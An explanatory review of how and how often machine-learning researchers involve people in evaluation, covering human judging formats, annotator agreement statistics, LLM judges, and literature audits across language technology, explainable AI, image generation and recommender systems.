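# Human involvement in evaluating machine-learning systems: why researchers value it and how often they use it

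## The three ways people take part in evaluation

Evaluation in machine learning means finding out how well a trained system does its job. Most of it happens without anyone reading the system's outputs. Researchers run the system on examples held back from training (the test set), and a program scores the results with what is called an automatic metric. A benchmark is a set of test items and a scoring rule that many groups share, and a typical paper reports that its new system beats earlier ones on a benchmark. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a review of machine-learning papers, found benchmark or comparison experiments in almost all of them.

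A program can score a system that labels photographs by counting the correct labels. Text is harder to score because a good summary can take many forms. The usual solution is to measure how much the system's text overlaps with a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU, the standard metric in translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart in summarisation, both count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found automatic metrics in about 95% of 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025.

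People can take part in evaluation by judging the system's outputs (human evaluation), by checking the test data (manual data validation), or by using the system while researchers observe or measure them (a user study). Suppose a hospital wants a tool that turns a specialist's letter into a short summary for the patient. The developers have 500 old letters, each with a patient summary that a doctor wrote at the time, and they score the tool by the word overlap between its summaries and the doctors'.

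### One tool, three kinds of check

Suppose a doctor's summary reads "Take 5 mg of warfarin each evening and see your GP in two weeks", and the tool writes the same sentence but with 50 mg. Thirteen of the fourteen words match, so single-word overlap is 93%. A correct paraphrase, "Your warfarin dose is 5 mg nightly; book a GP visit a fortnight from now", shares only five words with the doctor's summary and scores far worse.

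In human evaluation, anyone who reads the summary beside the letter can see the tenfold overdose and notice that the tool left out the date when the patient should stop taking another drug.

The judge may still not know that something is wrong with the data. A doctor writing to a patient often knows things that are not in the letter, such as a change of dose that morning. If the doctor's summary mentions the change, a tool that uses only the letter loses points for omitting it, and a tool trained on many such pairs learns to add facts that have no source. To find this problem, someone has to read the 500 pairs and compare each summary with its letter.

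Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, did roughly this with real records from a Boston hospital. Two annotators with medical training each spent 70 hours marking every unsupported fact in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. Adding such facts is normal practice for doctors, and the researchers did not count it as a medical error, but it becomes a problem when the summaries are used as training examples. After the team removed the unsupported facts from 100 such examples, Llama 2 (now an old model) trained on them produced an average of 1.55 unsupported facts per summary, down from 2.60. The comparison rests on 20 patient records and the counts varied widely between summaries, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Reading the model's outputs would have revealed the unsupported facts but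 not their source.

A user study of the hypothetical tool would give the summaries to patients and ask them to do a task such as sorting a week's pills into a box. It would show that some accurate summaries confuse people, which a doctor reading them might never guess. But if a summary incorrectly gives the dose as "50 mg", a patient who sorts out 50 mg has understood it perfectly. Unless the researchers compare the box with the original prescription, they will mistake the most dangerous output for a success.

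If the hospital then deploys the tool and tracks missed follow-up appointments, it is doing impact evaluation. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, uses this term for measuring how real-world use of a system changes the outcomes that matter to an organisation, for instance through a randomised controlled trial or a before-and-after comparison.

Researchers define these terms differently. In *HEDS 3.0*, a standard form for recording the details of human evaluations, Belz and Thomson (2024) put rating a text and performing a task with it in the same category. They call the rating intrinsic, because it concerns only the output, and the task extrinsic, because it concerns the output's effect on something else. Two counts of "human evaluation" in the literature can therefore differ simply because one includes user studies.

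### What the judges do

Belz and Thomson list ten ways of getting a response out of a participant. Five of them matter most here.

The simplest way to take part is to make a binary judgement, such as whether a letter supports every statement in its summary. Answers are quick to give and easy to count, but they don't show how serious an error is. A misspelt street name and a lethal dose both get a "no". A rating scale allows for degree. The judge scores the summary's clarity from 1 to 5, or says how strongly they agree that it is clear (a Likert scale). However, judges may interpret the scale differently, so one may give a 4 where another would give a 3.

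Pairwise choice avoids that problem, since the judge only has to say which of two summaries is better, but it needs careful set-up. In *ActReview* (2026), which tests a system for writing peer reviews, two annotators with reviewing experience compared pairs of outputs on 200 items. The researchers hid which system had written which text, shuffled the order and allowed ties. A pairwise choice cannot show whether either text is good enough to use.

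Some studies combine formats for this reason. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, mostly real past jobs, such as product designs and video edits. Three people compared each AI deliverable with the human freelancer's work and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The team had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards. At the benchmark's launch, the best agent passed on only 2.5% of projects, so accept-or-reject verdicts could barely separate one agent from another. The study also used pairwise choices between two agents' deliverables, which could show differences between the agents.

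Marking specific errors is slower than giving a score but much more informative. For *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023), six clinicians went through machine-written summaries of hospital stays piece by piece and labelled errors such as incorrect or missing details. They also separated minor errors from critical ones, which could harm the patient's present or future treatment. A hospital choosing between two tools would learn far more from a table of these errors than from an average clarity score.

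The last format, task performance, measures how well people do a task using a system's output rather than what they think of the output. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, described in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), participants used two decision-support systems. They rated one as more helpful and trusted it more, but made significantly better decisions with the other. If similar results are at all common, high ratings are weak evidence that a system helps people.

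No format for collecting human judgements has become the norm. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 language-technology papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge longer generated texts. Binary judgements appeared in 26%, pairwise choices and Likert scales in 22% each, other numeric scales in 21%, sorting into categories in 13% and ranking in 3%. Some papers used more than one format.

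### Who the judges are

Crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit and pay through online task platforms, are available in large numbers and have no stake in the result. They can judge whether a patient summary reads well, but most could not tell whether 50 mg of warfarin is a plausible dose. Reiter also warns that some now cheat by having a language model do the task.

When a system writes medical summaries for patients, domain experts such as cardiologists can check the dose, but they are scarce and may not notice a word that patients don't know. The paper's own authors are always available and know exactly what the system should do, but they also want it to outperform other systems. Only the patients, who are the real users, can show whether they understand the summary, but they are unlikely to notice if it is false.

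Mei and colleagues found that, among papers that gave some information about their annotators, 50% used people they described as domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors. These groups can overlap. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, both annotators were sixth-year medical students who worked in a hospital, and both co-authored the paper. The team shuffled the summaries so that the annotators could not tell which model had produced each one. This removes one way an author's hopes could bias the labels, though probably not every way.

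### Measuring whether judges agree

If two doctors give the same summary opposite verdicts, a single doctor's verdict is not worth much. Researchers therefore often have several people judge the same items and report inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage of matching answers is easy to compute and easy to misread, because two people who answer at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

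κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label 100 summaries "good" or "bad". Each calls 70 summaries good, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If their answers were independent, both would say "good" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the items and "bad" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect. This is labelled "moderate" on one widely used scale, but its cut-offs are only a convention.

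Mei and colleagues tested their own coders on yes-or-no questions about five papers. The coders matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

The same raw agreement can mean something quite different when one answer is much more common. If the two annotators again agree on 80 summaries but each calls 90 summaries good, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. The annotators never agree that a summary is bad, though bad summaries are presumably what the hospital most wanted to identify.

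Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on whether an AI deliverable was acceptable. But almost none were acceptable, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of the deliverables would agree about 94.2% of the time, so the raw figure is not evidence that the judges accepted the same ones. Agreement on pairwise comparisons was lower, at 56.9%, but judges choosing randomly among the three possible answers would agree only 33% of the time. Correcting for chance gives about 0.36, which is modest but clearly better than guessing. Only 5.9% of the time did one judge prefer the first deliverable and another the second.

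Agreement can be low even when people evaluate carefully. Mei and colleagues point out that agreement scores mix differences of opinion with the effects of unclear instructions. Two patients, for example, may disagree about whether a summary is reassuring.

### Testing explanations

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make a model's behaviour understandable to people, has its own scheme for deciding how much human involvement a test needs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three levels. Suppose the letter tool also highlights the passages in the letter that it used to write each sentence of the summary.

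- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors approve summaries with and without the highlights, and the researchers count how many errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline: how much would highlights chosen by a human colleague help?
- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, which lay people can do. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the explanation, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change.
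- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a stand-in for quality, such as how few words the tool highlights.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without people most appropriate once human experiments have validated the type of model being evaluated. They also accept it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Its weakness is that the measure used in place of human judgment may not match that judgment. Schuff and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the explanations of ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard, and the leaderboard's automatic scores correlated poorly with the ratings.

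*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects serious arguments from the literature against relying on people to judge explanations. People tend to favour simple explanations that match what they already expected. If the letter tool used the hospital's letterhead to guess the diagnosis, a doctor would find an accurate highlight of the letterhead absurd, while a misleading highlight of the symptoms would look right. People are therefore poor judges of whether an explanation reflects what the model did. Automatic tests that change the input and measure the effect on the output are better suited to that question, but people are still needed to judge whether the explanation helps anyone.

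### From linguistic argument to LLM judges

Reiter, who finished a PhD on text generation in 1990, has described how the field's evaluation habits developed. The main text-generation conference that year had 25 papers, and none tested a hypothesis with numbers. Researchers argued that their grammar handled some construction better or made systems easier to build. By 2000, metrics, human ratings and task-based tests were all in use, with no agreed standard. By 2010, BLEU and ROUGE were compulsory in practice for translation and summarisation, and human evaluation had become unusual at the large language-technology conferences. The smaller text-generation community still insisted on human evaluation, usually with Likert scales or rankings. This is one participant's account, and its paper counts come from a single small conference, but it suggests that researchers often left people out of evaluation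 well before large language models arrived.

Those models then made the metrics less useful. Measuring overlap with a human-written reference makes little sense when the system may write better than the human did, and asking judges about fluency is less useful when nearly every output is fluent. Researchers turned to LLM judges, which are language models that rate the outputs of other models. By 2025, these appeared in more text-generation papers than human judges did, by Yang and colleagues' count. Reiter thinks LLM judges work well in some cases and badly in others, and complains that many researchers never check whether they work in their own case. Human evaluation has also changed. In more studies, researchers now ask knowledgeable people to mark specific errors instead of asking crowdworkers for a score out of five.

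## How often language-technology papers involve people

Estimates of how often researchers involve people come mostly from literature audits, which sample published papers and count what the authors report. Of several recent audits in language technology, the most detailed on human evaluation is by Mei and colleagues, whose figures on rating formats and annotators appeared in the previous section. They started from 9,172 papers at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2023 to 2025.

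The audit covers long-form generation, where a system writes free-form text such as summaries, stories or conversational replies. Mei and colleagues excluded translation and code. Automatic metrics work poorly on free-form text, so human evaluation should be more common here than almost anywhere else in the field.

### Counting the papers

Mei and colleagues first filtered the papers with a keyword search for terms such as "dialogue" and "summarization". One match anywhere in the text was enough, so the search kept 8,408 papers, or 92%. They then used three language models to classify each remaining paper by whether it studied long-form generation and whether people evaluated the outputs. A paper counted as meeting a criterion if at least two models classified it that way. By this measure, 3,620 papers studied long-form generation, and 1,891 of those (52%) included human evaluation.

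Adding up the counts for each conference gives the yearly picture:

| Year | All papers | Long-form papers | Long-form papers with human evaluation | Share of long-form papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,314 | 731 | 446 | 61% | 19% |
| 2024 | 2,810 | 871 | 573 | 66% | 20% |
| 2025 | 4,048 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% | 22% |

Mei and colleagues describe the proportion of papers with human evaluation as stable at around 20%. This figure, shown in the last column, counts human evaluation only in long-form papers but divides by all conference papers, so a translation paper that used human judges lowers it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 80% of papers involved no people.

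The steady 20% also hides two large changes that happen to cancel out. The share of all papers is the product of two other shares:

share of all papers = (share that study long-form generation) × (share of those with human evaluation)

Papers on long-form generation rose from 32% of all papers in 2023 to 50% in 2025, while the share of them that used human evaluation fell from 61% to 43%. As a result, long-form papers with human evaluation went from 19% of all papers to 22%. Their number grew from 446 to 872, but the number of long-form papers without human evaluation grew much faster, from 285 to 1,146.

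The whole drop came in 2025, after a small rise in 2024. Every 2025 conference had a lower share than any earlier one. The highest share in 2025 was 48%, and the lowest before then was 55%.

Annotators read 356 of the papers that the filtering models had accepted and found that 72 did not qualify, either because they were not about long-form generation or because they had no human evaluation. Mei and colleagues also checked 50 long-form papers that the models had rejected for lacking human evaluation, and found it in three. If these error rates held in every year, and if all the wrongly accepted papers lacked human evaluation, the shares would be 51%, 55% and 38%. The shares are therefore uncertain by about ten percentage points, but the drop remains. It would disappear only if the models had missed human evaluation in about a third of the 2025 papers they rejected, compared with the 6% found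 in the check.

### Whether researchers changed their habits

A falling share of papers with human evaluation could mean that researchers who used to recruit judges have stopped, or that the count now includes new kinds of paper. The second explanation is plausible because the number of long-form papers more than doubled in a single year, and many of the added papers may come from areas where human evaluation was never usual.

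Among the text-generation papers Yang and colleagues counted, including papers on translation, the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025. In a regression that held other factors fixed, papers on translation or question answering were about half as likely to include human evaluation as papers on other tasks, while the choice of conference made no clear difference. Only 26% of translation papers included human evaluation, and question answering was growing quickly.

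A 2025 paper was still only 0.86 times as likely as a 2020 paper to include human evaluation, after controlling for task, conference and the use of LLM judges. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 1.00, so the data are barely compatible with no change. The regression also distinguishes only four tasks, and "dialogue" in 2025 covers very different work from "dialogue" in 2020. Some decline in the use of human evaluation seems likely even among similar papers, but this is not strong evidence for it.

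Both audits used language models to read the papers, but a third was done by hand. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) read 110 papers from 2023: every main-track paper at the International Conference on Natural Language Generation and the generation-track papers from the ACL's annual meeting. They found automatic metrics in 98 papers, human evaluation in 59 and both in 53.

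Their text gives 102 papers with an evaluation, but the printed percentages (56.73% for human evaluation and 94.23% for metrics) are only correct if the total is 104. The counts also add up to 104 (98 papers with metrics, plus 59 with human evaluation, minus 53 with both). Of those 104 papers, 57% involved human judges and 43% relied on metrics alone. The 57% is reassuringly close to the 61% that Mei and colleagues' filters give for the same year, though the two samples cover somewhat different tasks.

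Human evaluation is less common outside text generation. Yang and colleagues' models identified people judging generated outputs in 26.5% of the 14,171 papers they processed across all topics. This figure is probably too high because, in a hand-checked sample, the models identified every human evaluation but a quarter of the papers they flagged did not qualify.

The highest figure comes from the study with the widest definition. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) counted any human annotation, including people labelling a new dataset or taking a test to set a human baseline. In a random sample of 3,000 papers from 2018 to 2025, 36% had some, so even by this definition most papers describe no new human judgements.

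### What the papers disclose about their judges

It is hard to judge the quality of a human evaluation just from knowing that a paper includes one, so Mei and colleagues coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand, using 37 questions. Twenty of these asked whether the paper included information a reader would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation.

The coding was lenient, since a paper got credit for saying anything on a point, however vague. Even so, the median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria, only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20. Some criteria don't apply to every study. For example, authors who label the outputs themselves have no wages to report. Mei and colleagues allow for this and still expect most studies to meet 15 or 16.

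| Detail | Share of the 284 papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities the annotators judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Anything about the annotators' background | 71% |
| Reason for choosing those qualities | 52% |
| Instructions to annotators | 52% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Method for resolving disagreements | 31% |
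| Pay | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Ethics determination | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Filtering of poor-quality responses | 6% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

Authors usually report what the annotators judged and how much of it, but are much less likely to report what readers need to decide whether to believe the result. About half of the papers with more than one annotator reported how much the annotators agreed. Nine in ten papers gave a score for human judgement without indicating its uncertainty.

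The evaluations were mostly small. Where authors gave a number, three annotators was the most common choice (32% of papers), followed by two (20%). Using three seems to be a convention that researchers copy from one another. The median evaluation covered 170 items, with a range from 10 to 23,040. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many judgements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Mei and colleagues found no consistency in how authors chose or justified their sample sizes.

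The coding has two weaknesses. Only one person coded each paper, although the coders had trained for three weeks and one of the lead authors later spot-checked 105 papers that others had coded. Coders also recorded only the first human evaluation in each paper, so they would have missed a better-documented one later in the paper.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had a language model extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, after checking that it agreed with settled human labels about as well as two human coders agreed with each other. They counted instructions as available only if someone could realistically repeat the task from the published guidelines. Just 34% of tasks met this standard, compared with 52% of papers under Mei and colleagues' looser rule. Papers mentioned annotator training for only 19% of tasks.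 These rates may overstate how often the field as a whole reports such details, because the search selected papers that mention annotation in their title or abstract.

They found that researchers who built a dataset described their annotators much more fully than researchers who evaluated a model, throughout the period from 2018 to 2025. One plausible reason is that the labels are the main product of a dataset paper, whereas human evaluation is often supporting evidence in a paper about a new model, even though the paper's central claim may depend on it.

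In 2022 the ACL conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Reporting had already been improving since 2018. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found a modest step up in 2022 and slower improvement afterwards, so they detected no large immediate effect from the checklist. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading.

### People as a check on LLM judges

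Researchers increasingly use human evaluation to check LLM judges, as well as to compare systems. People judge a sample of outputs, and if an LLM judge's ratings are similar to theirs, researchers can use it to score the rest.

Mei and colleagues say this practice is on the rise, but their yearly figures are uneven. At the EMNLP conference, people and an LLM judged the same qualities in 4% of papers in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. EMNLP is one of the field's largest conferences, so small numbers are unlikely to explain the swing, but labelling errors might. A language model produced these figures, and on this question it matched the human coders only 76% of the time. At best, the figures show that the share was higher after 2023. They don't establish a trend, and the rise to 30% and the fall to 12% may both be artefacts of the labelling. Judging the same qualities is also a loose sign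 of checking, because authors can collect both sets of scores without comparing them.

Yang and colleagues checked whether papers compared LLM judges with human evaluation. Of 679 text-generation papers that used an LLM judge, 433 also used human evaluation, and 254, or about 37% of the 679, explicitly compared the two on their own task. Among the 179 papers that used both but didn't compare them, about three quarters used at least one criterion in both evaluations. Their authors seem to have had the data for a comparison and not reported one.

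The share of text-generation papers using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation declined. But in Yang and colleagues' regression, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. Perhaps authors who take evaluation seriously use more evaluation methods of every kind, or perhaps reviewers expect some human evaluation to support an LLM judge. LLM judges may still be replacing human evaluation in some cases, because some researchers who would have recruited people in 2020 may now use an LLM judge alone, and a comparison between papers would not reveal this.

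### Measuring effects on real users

Evaluations of real-world impact are far rarer than other forms of human involvement. *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2026) estimates that about 0.1% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, include one.

Reiter first looked for impact evaluations in the industry track of EMNLP 2024, which is for papers about real applications and seemed most likely to include them. Reiter read all 122 abstracts, and the full paper whenever the abstract suggested an impact evaluation. Ten papers (8%) had one. Six of these evaluations were A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows some users the old system and others the new one and compares what they do.

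Reiter then used these ten papers to help choose search terms for the whole archive, which held 105,850 papers in March 2025. The terms were "deployed", "A/B test", "clinical trial" and two names for before-and-after studies. They matched the title or abstract of 537 papers, of which 41 reported numbers from a deployed system. Four industry-track papers that the search had missed bring the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

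Raising the estimate from 0.04% to 0.1% is a judgement call. The search terms caught six of the ten known papers, so scaling up the 41 papers proportionally gives about 68, or 0.06%. Reiter goes higher, with a range of 0.05% to 0.2%. That seems reasonable, because Reiter chose the terms to fit those ten papers and they probably work less well on others. Any correction based on ten papers is still uncertain, but the exact figure hardly matters when even the top of the range is one paper in 500.

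A fairer criticism is that the denominator includes the archive's theoretical work, position papers and speculative ideas, where Reiter does not expect impact evaluations. The 8% from the industry track is more informative, because those papers are supposed to be about real use, but it is still low. Reiter also counted only numerical results, which leaves out purely qualitative studies such as observations of how staff use a tool.

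Papers with impact data often gave it little space. Only 14 of the 45 spent at least half a page on the impact evaluation and included a table or figure from it. One paper on matching delivery addresses described its offline metrics in detail but gave only a few sentences to a live test in which delivery defects fell by nearly 9%. Reiter had helped to run the only clinical trial among the 45, which randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a computer-tailored letter about quitting, a fixed letter or just a thank-you note. After six months, the tailored letters had shown no benefit. The quitting rate was highest among smokers who received the fixed letter, though the difference was not statistically significant.

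A search of the ACL Anthology misses some trials of language technology published in medical journals. But in *More on evaluating impact*, Reiter points to a systematic review by a student, Mengxuan Sun, of language technology in cancer care. The review also covered medical venues, and none of its papers had anything close to an impact evaluation.

### What a count of papers misses

All these audits count only what authors reported. A team may read hundreds of outputs while building a system, notice made-up dates, and fix the problem. If the paper reports only the final metric scores, an auditor will record no human involvement. Nobody knows how common this is. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say they do not treat missing details as evidence that a practice was absent, and the same caution applies to evaluations that a paper doesn't mention.

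People at several companies told Reiter after the survey came out that they run impact evaluations but cannot publish them because the results are commercially confidential. Companies are also reluctant to publish bad news about their products. The 0.1% estimate therefore covers only work that the research community can read, and the actual amount of testing could be much larger.

Counting papers can also make human involvement look more substantial than it is. A yes-or-no audit treats two authors who glance at ten outputs the same as a team of specialists who spend weeks on thousands. The share of papers with human evaluation could therefore rise without the evidence improving, or fall with little harm if the evaluations that disappeared were careless. The low reporting scores make it hard to tell whether careless or careful evaluations are disappearing.

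An audit also cannot show why authors left people out. They might have lacked money or time, or had a task where a program can check the answers adequately, and the text rarely makes clear which. Schmidtová and colleagues looked for stated reasons behind more than 600 uses of automatic metrics and found none for 77% of them. In about 10%, the authors said they were following earlier work. In only five cases did they justify the metric by saying it agrees with human judgement.

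## How often papers in other fields involve people

Mei and colleagues found that about half of language-technology papers on long-form generation include human evaluation. In explainable AI, estimates of how often researchers test their methods on people range from 0.7% to 22%, largely because the two counts used very different ways of finding human studies. Both figures are lower than the share for long-form generation, although one would expect a higher share because a claim that a method makes a model understandable is a claim about people.

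### Two counts in explainable AI

The lower figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints, for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning". They found 18,254 papers from the past decade. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these by hand, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the other 237.

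Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, which is the product of two very different shares:

0.70% (papers with a human study found) = 1.39% (papers that match the human-testing terms) × 50.6% (matching papers with a human study)

Without the off-topic papers, the last share is 54%, though Suh and colleagues also report it as 56%. They therefore found a human study in about half of the papers they read. The total is tiny because of the 1.39%, which depends on how authors word their titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the other 18,001 papers.

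The 0.7% is a lower bound, because the search could have missed many papers that involve people. The printed search string does not contain "study" or "participants", so it would miss an abstract that says "we ran a user study with 40 participants", even though "user study" is a standard name for this kind of experiment. It would also miss a paper that mentions its experiment only in the main text.

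Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the rate would be only 7%, but the error could be larger. They also write that fewer than eight in every 1,000 papers that do not mention humans provide evidence from people. Their data cannot support this, because all 128 human studies came from papers that did mention humans. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, published a summary that repeats the mistake. In it, Suh says the team had expected a rate of 30% or 40%.

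Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, searched five years of papers from only nine conferences, using terms that included "user study" and "participant". They still found 97 papers in which people assessed explanations, about three quarters as many as Suh and colleagues found in the whole database over a decade. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 100 articles with 121 human studies, which had between 3 and 680 participants. These collections may overlap, so adding them would not give a better total, but they make it very likely that Suh and colleagues missed many studies.

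The higher figure comes from Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers instead of relying on abstracts. They searched twelve leading conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles with words such as "explain" or "interpret" and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and the like left 494. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and 312 introduced a new one. Among the 312:

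- 22% included a user study.
- 58% included a quantitative test of the explanations.
- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked right.

The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the years, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%. Researchers were testing their explanations more, but mostly without people. Only 23% of the user studies recruited domain experts, so about 5% of all 312 papers included a study with experts.

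The 22% covers only prominent conferences up to 2020, so it is not a rate for the whole field either. Nauta and colleagues also did not read appendices, where authors may put a small study. Their set of papers was much narrower than the 18,254, which probably include many that apply an existing explanation method to another subject, such as predicting crop yields, and make no new claim about what people understand. Suh and colleagues tried to correct for irrelevant papers by assuming that 6% of the full set was off topic, as in the papers they read, but those papers had all mentioned human testing and may not be typical. The true rate across the literature is probably well above 0.7% and somewhat below 22%.

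As in language technology, a human study can be too weak to support the claim. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In some, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable. Others compared the new explanation with one that was clearly worse, for example because it had grammatical errors.

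### Reasons for not testing explanations on people

In the 109 papers that mentioned human testing but had no human study, Suh and colleagues found that authors gave several reasons for leaving people out.

Some authors say their model is explainable by design, meaning that the model is its own explanation, as a short decision tree is. Such an explanation cannot misdescribe the model, but people may still be unable to follow it. Nauta and colleagues cite the objection that even a fully transparent model can become too large for a person to grasp. A decision tree with five thousand questions, for example, is explainable by design but not easy to read.

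Other authors compare their explanations with labels that people had already made. For the hospital's letter tool, they might check whether it highlights the passages a doctor marked as important. Matching highlights can still misrepresent what the tool did, as in the letterhead example, and a doctor who sees them may still approve a summary with the wrong dose. Training a model on data from people, which some papers gave as another ground, has the same weakness.

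In a few cases, domain experts had helped develop the model. Their involvement makes a useful explanation more likely, but Suh and colleagues cite earlier work by one of their team in which experts were far too confident that they understood methods they had helped create.

Many papers treat an explanation as obviously clear because it is short or in plain language. This is the weakest of the grounds, since people can misread even short text. In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better but had mixed effects on how well they understood it. If users can misjudge their own understanding, the person who designed the explanation can certainly misjudge it too.

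There are better arguments for leaving people out of early evaluations. Nauta and colleagues note that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. Others worry that testing an early prototype on users can lead researchers to abandon a good idea. These are reasons to use automatic tests during development, but they do not justify claiming in the finished paper that people will understand the result.

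Suh and colleagues make one exception, for scientists who use explanations to discover how something in nature works, because experts can check the proposed principle directly. They give less weight to the complaint that participants are biased or unrepresentative, since the same is true of the benchmark datasets that researchers use every day. That is fair, although a benchmark is easy to reuse, while each new explanation method needs a new study.

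### Images and video

Image generation, like text generation, has no single correct output. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 37 papers on generating images from written descriptions. Most came from three large computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022, and the team added some newer ones. Twenty papers (54%) included human evaluation, and the other 17 used only automatic measures. With so few papers, the rate is imprecise. If the papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 69%.

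The most popular automatic measure, FID, compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Resizing or compressing the images can change the score considerably even when people barely notice a difference. Otani and colleagues conclude that such measures should not be the only test.

The human evaluations were also poorly documented. Only four of the 20 papers gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported inter-annotator agreement. Many used fewer than 100 images per model, whereas Otani and colleagues needed more than 500 to get a stable ranking in their experiment.

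Human evaluation has become less common in image captioning research. According to *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024), every paper from 2010 to 2014 had human evaluation. The share began to decline in 2015, a year after the release of MS COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Over the whole period, only 94 papers (30%) had human evaluation. The review suggests that large datasets made human judging harder and that better automatic metrics made it seem less necessary. Shared reference captions also let teams compare automatic scores, which must have been tempting whether or not the metric was good.

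In these fields too, a yes-or-no count of papers with human evaluation doesn't show who the evaluators were or how many took part. *VFIG* (2026), which presents a system for converting pictures of complex figures into editable graphics, reports a pairwise human evaluation in which the annotators were the paper's authors and their collaborators. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024) lists one paper with five annotators and another with 240, and both count as having human evaluation.

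These reviews each cover one task. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from computer vision, medical imaging and language technology, of which 195 evaluated a model. It sorted the metrics into nine categories, all of them automatic, so it shows how heavily these fields rely on computed scores but not how many papers also used human judges. Even for these scores, only 26 of the 195 papers gave error bars or another measure of variation.

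### Recommendation and education

Researchers who build recommender systems can test them on people's past behaviour instead of recruiting participants. In an offline test, they hide some of the films a user watched and check whether the system would have suggested them.

In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers on recommender systems that try to match the mix of a user's past preferences. For example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list with about 70% romances. Of these papers, 88% used offline tests, four (8%) had user studies, and one (2%) tested a system online with real users. Another had no experimental results. The topic is narrow, but they note that other surveys of recommender research also found that offline tests dominate.

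Offline data contain real human choices, but the users made those choices without seeing the new recommendations. An offline test therefore gives a system no credit for suggesting an unfamiliar film that the user would have loved. The single online test, an A/B test of a method that adjusts how many popular items each user sees, suggests that this limitation matters. The method promoted less popular items without reducing the click rate. Researchers usually assume that this kind of calibration reduces accuracy, and offline tests have sometimes shown that it does. One field test is not enough to rule out the trade-off in practice, but more offline tests would not settle the question either.

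The four user studies had between 32 and 500 participants. In the largest, users chose more low-budget and lesser-known films without thinking less of the recommendations. They did not notice that the list was fairer unless the system told them. A test on old viewing records could not have revealed either reaction.

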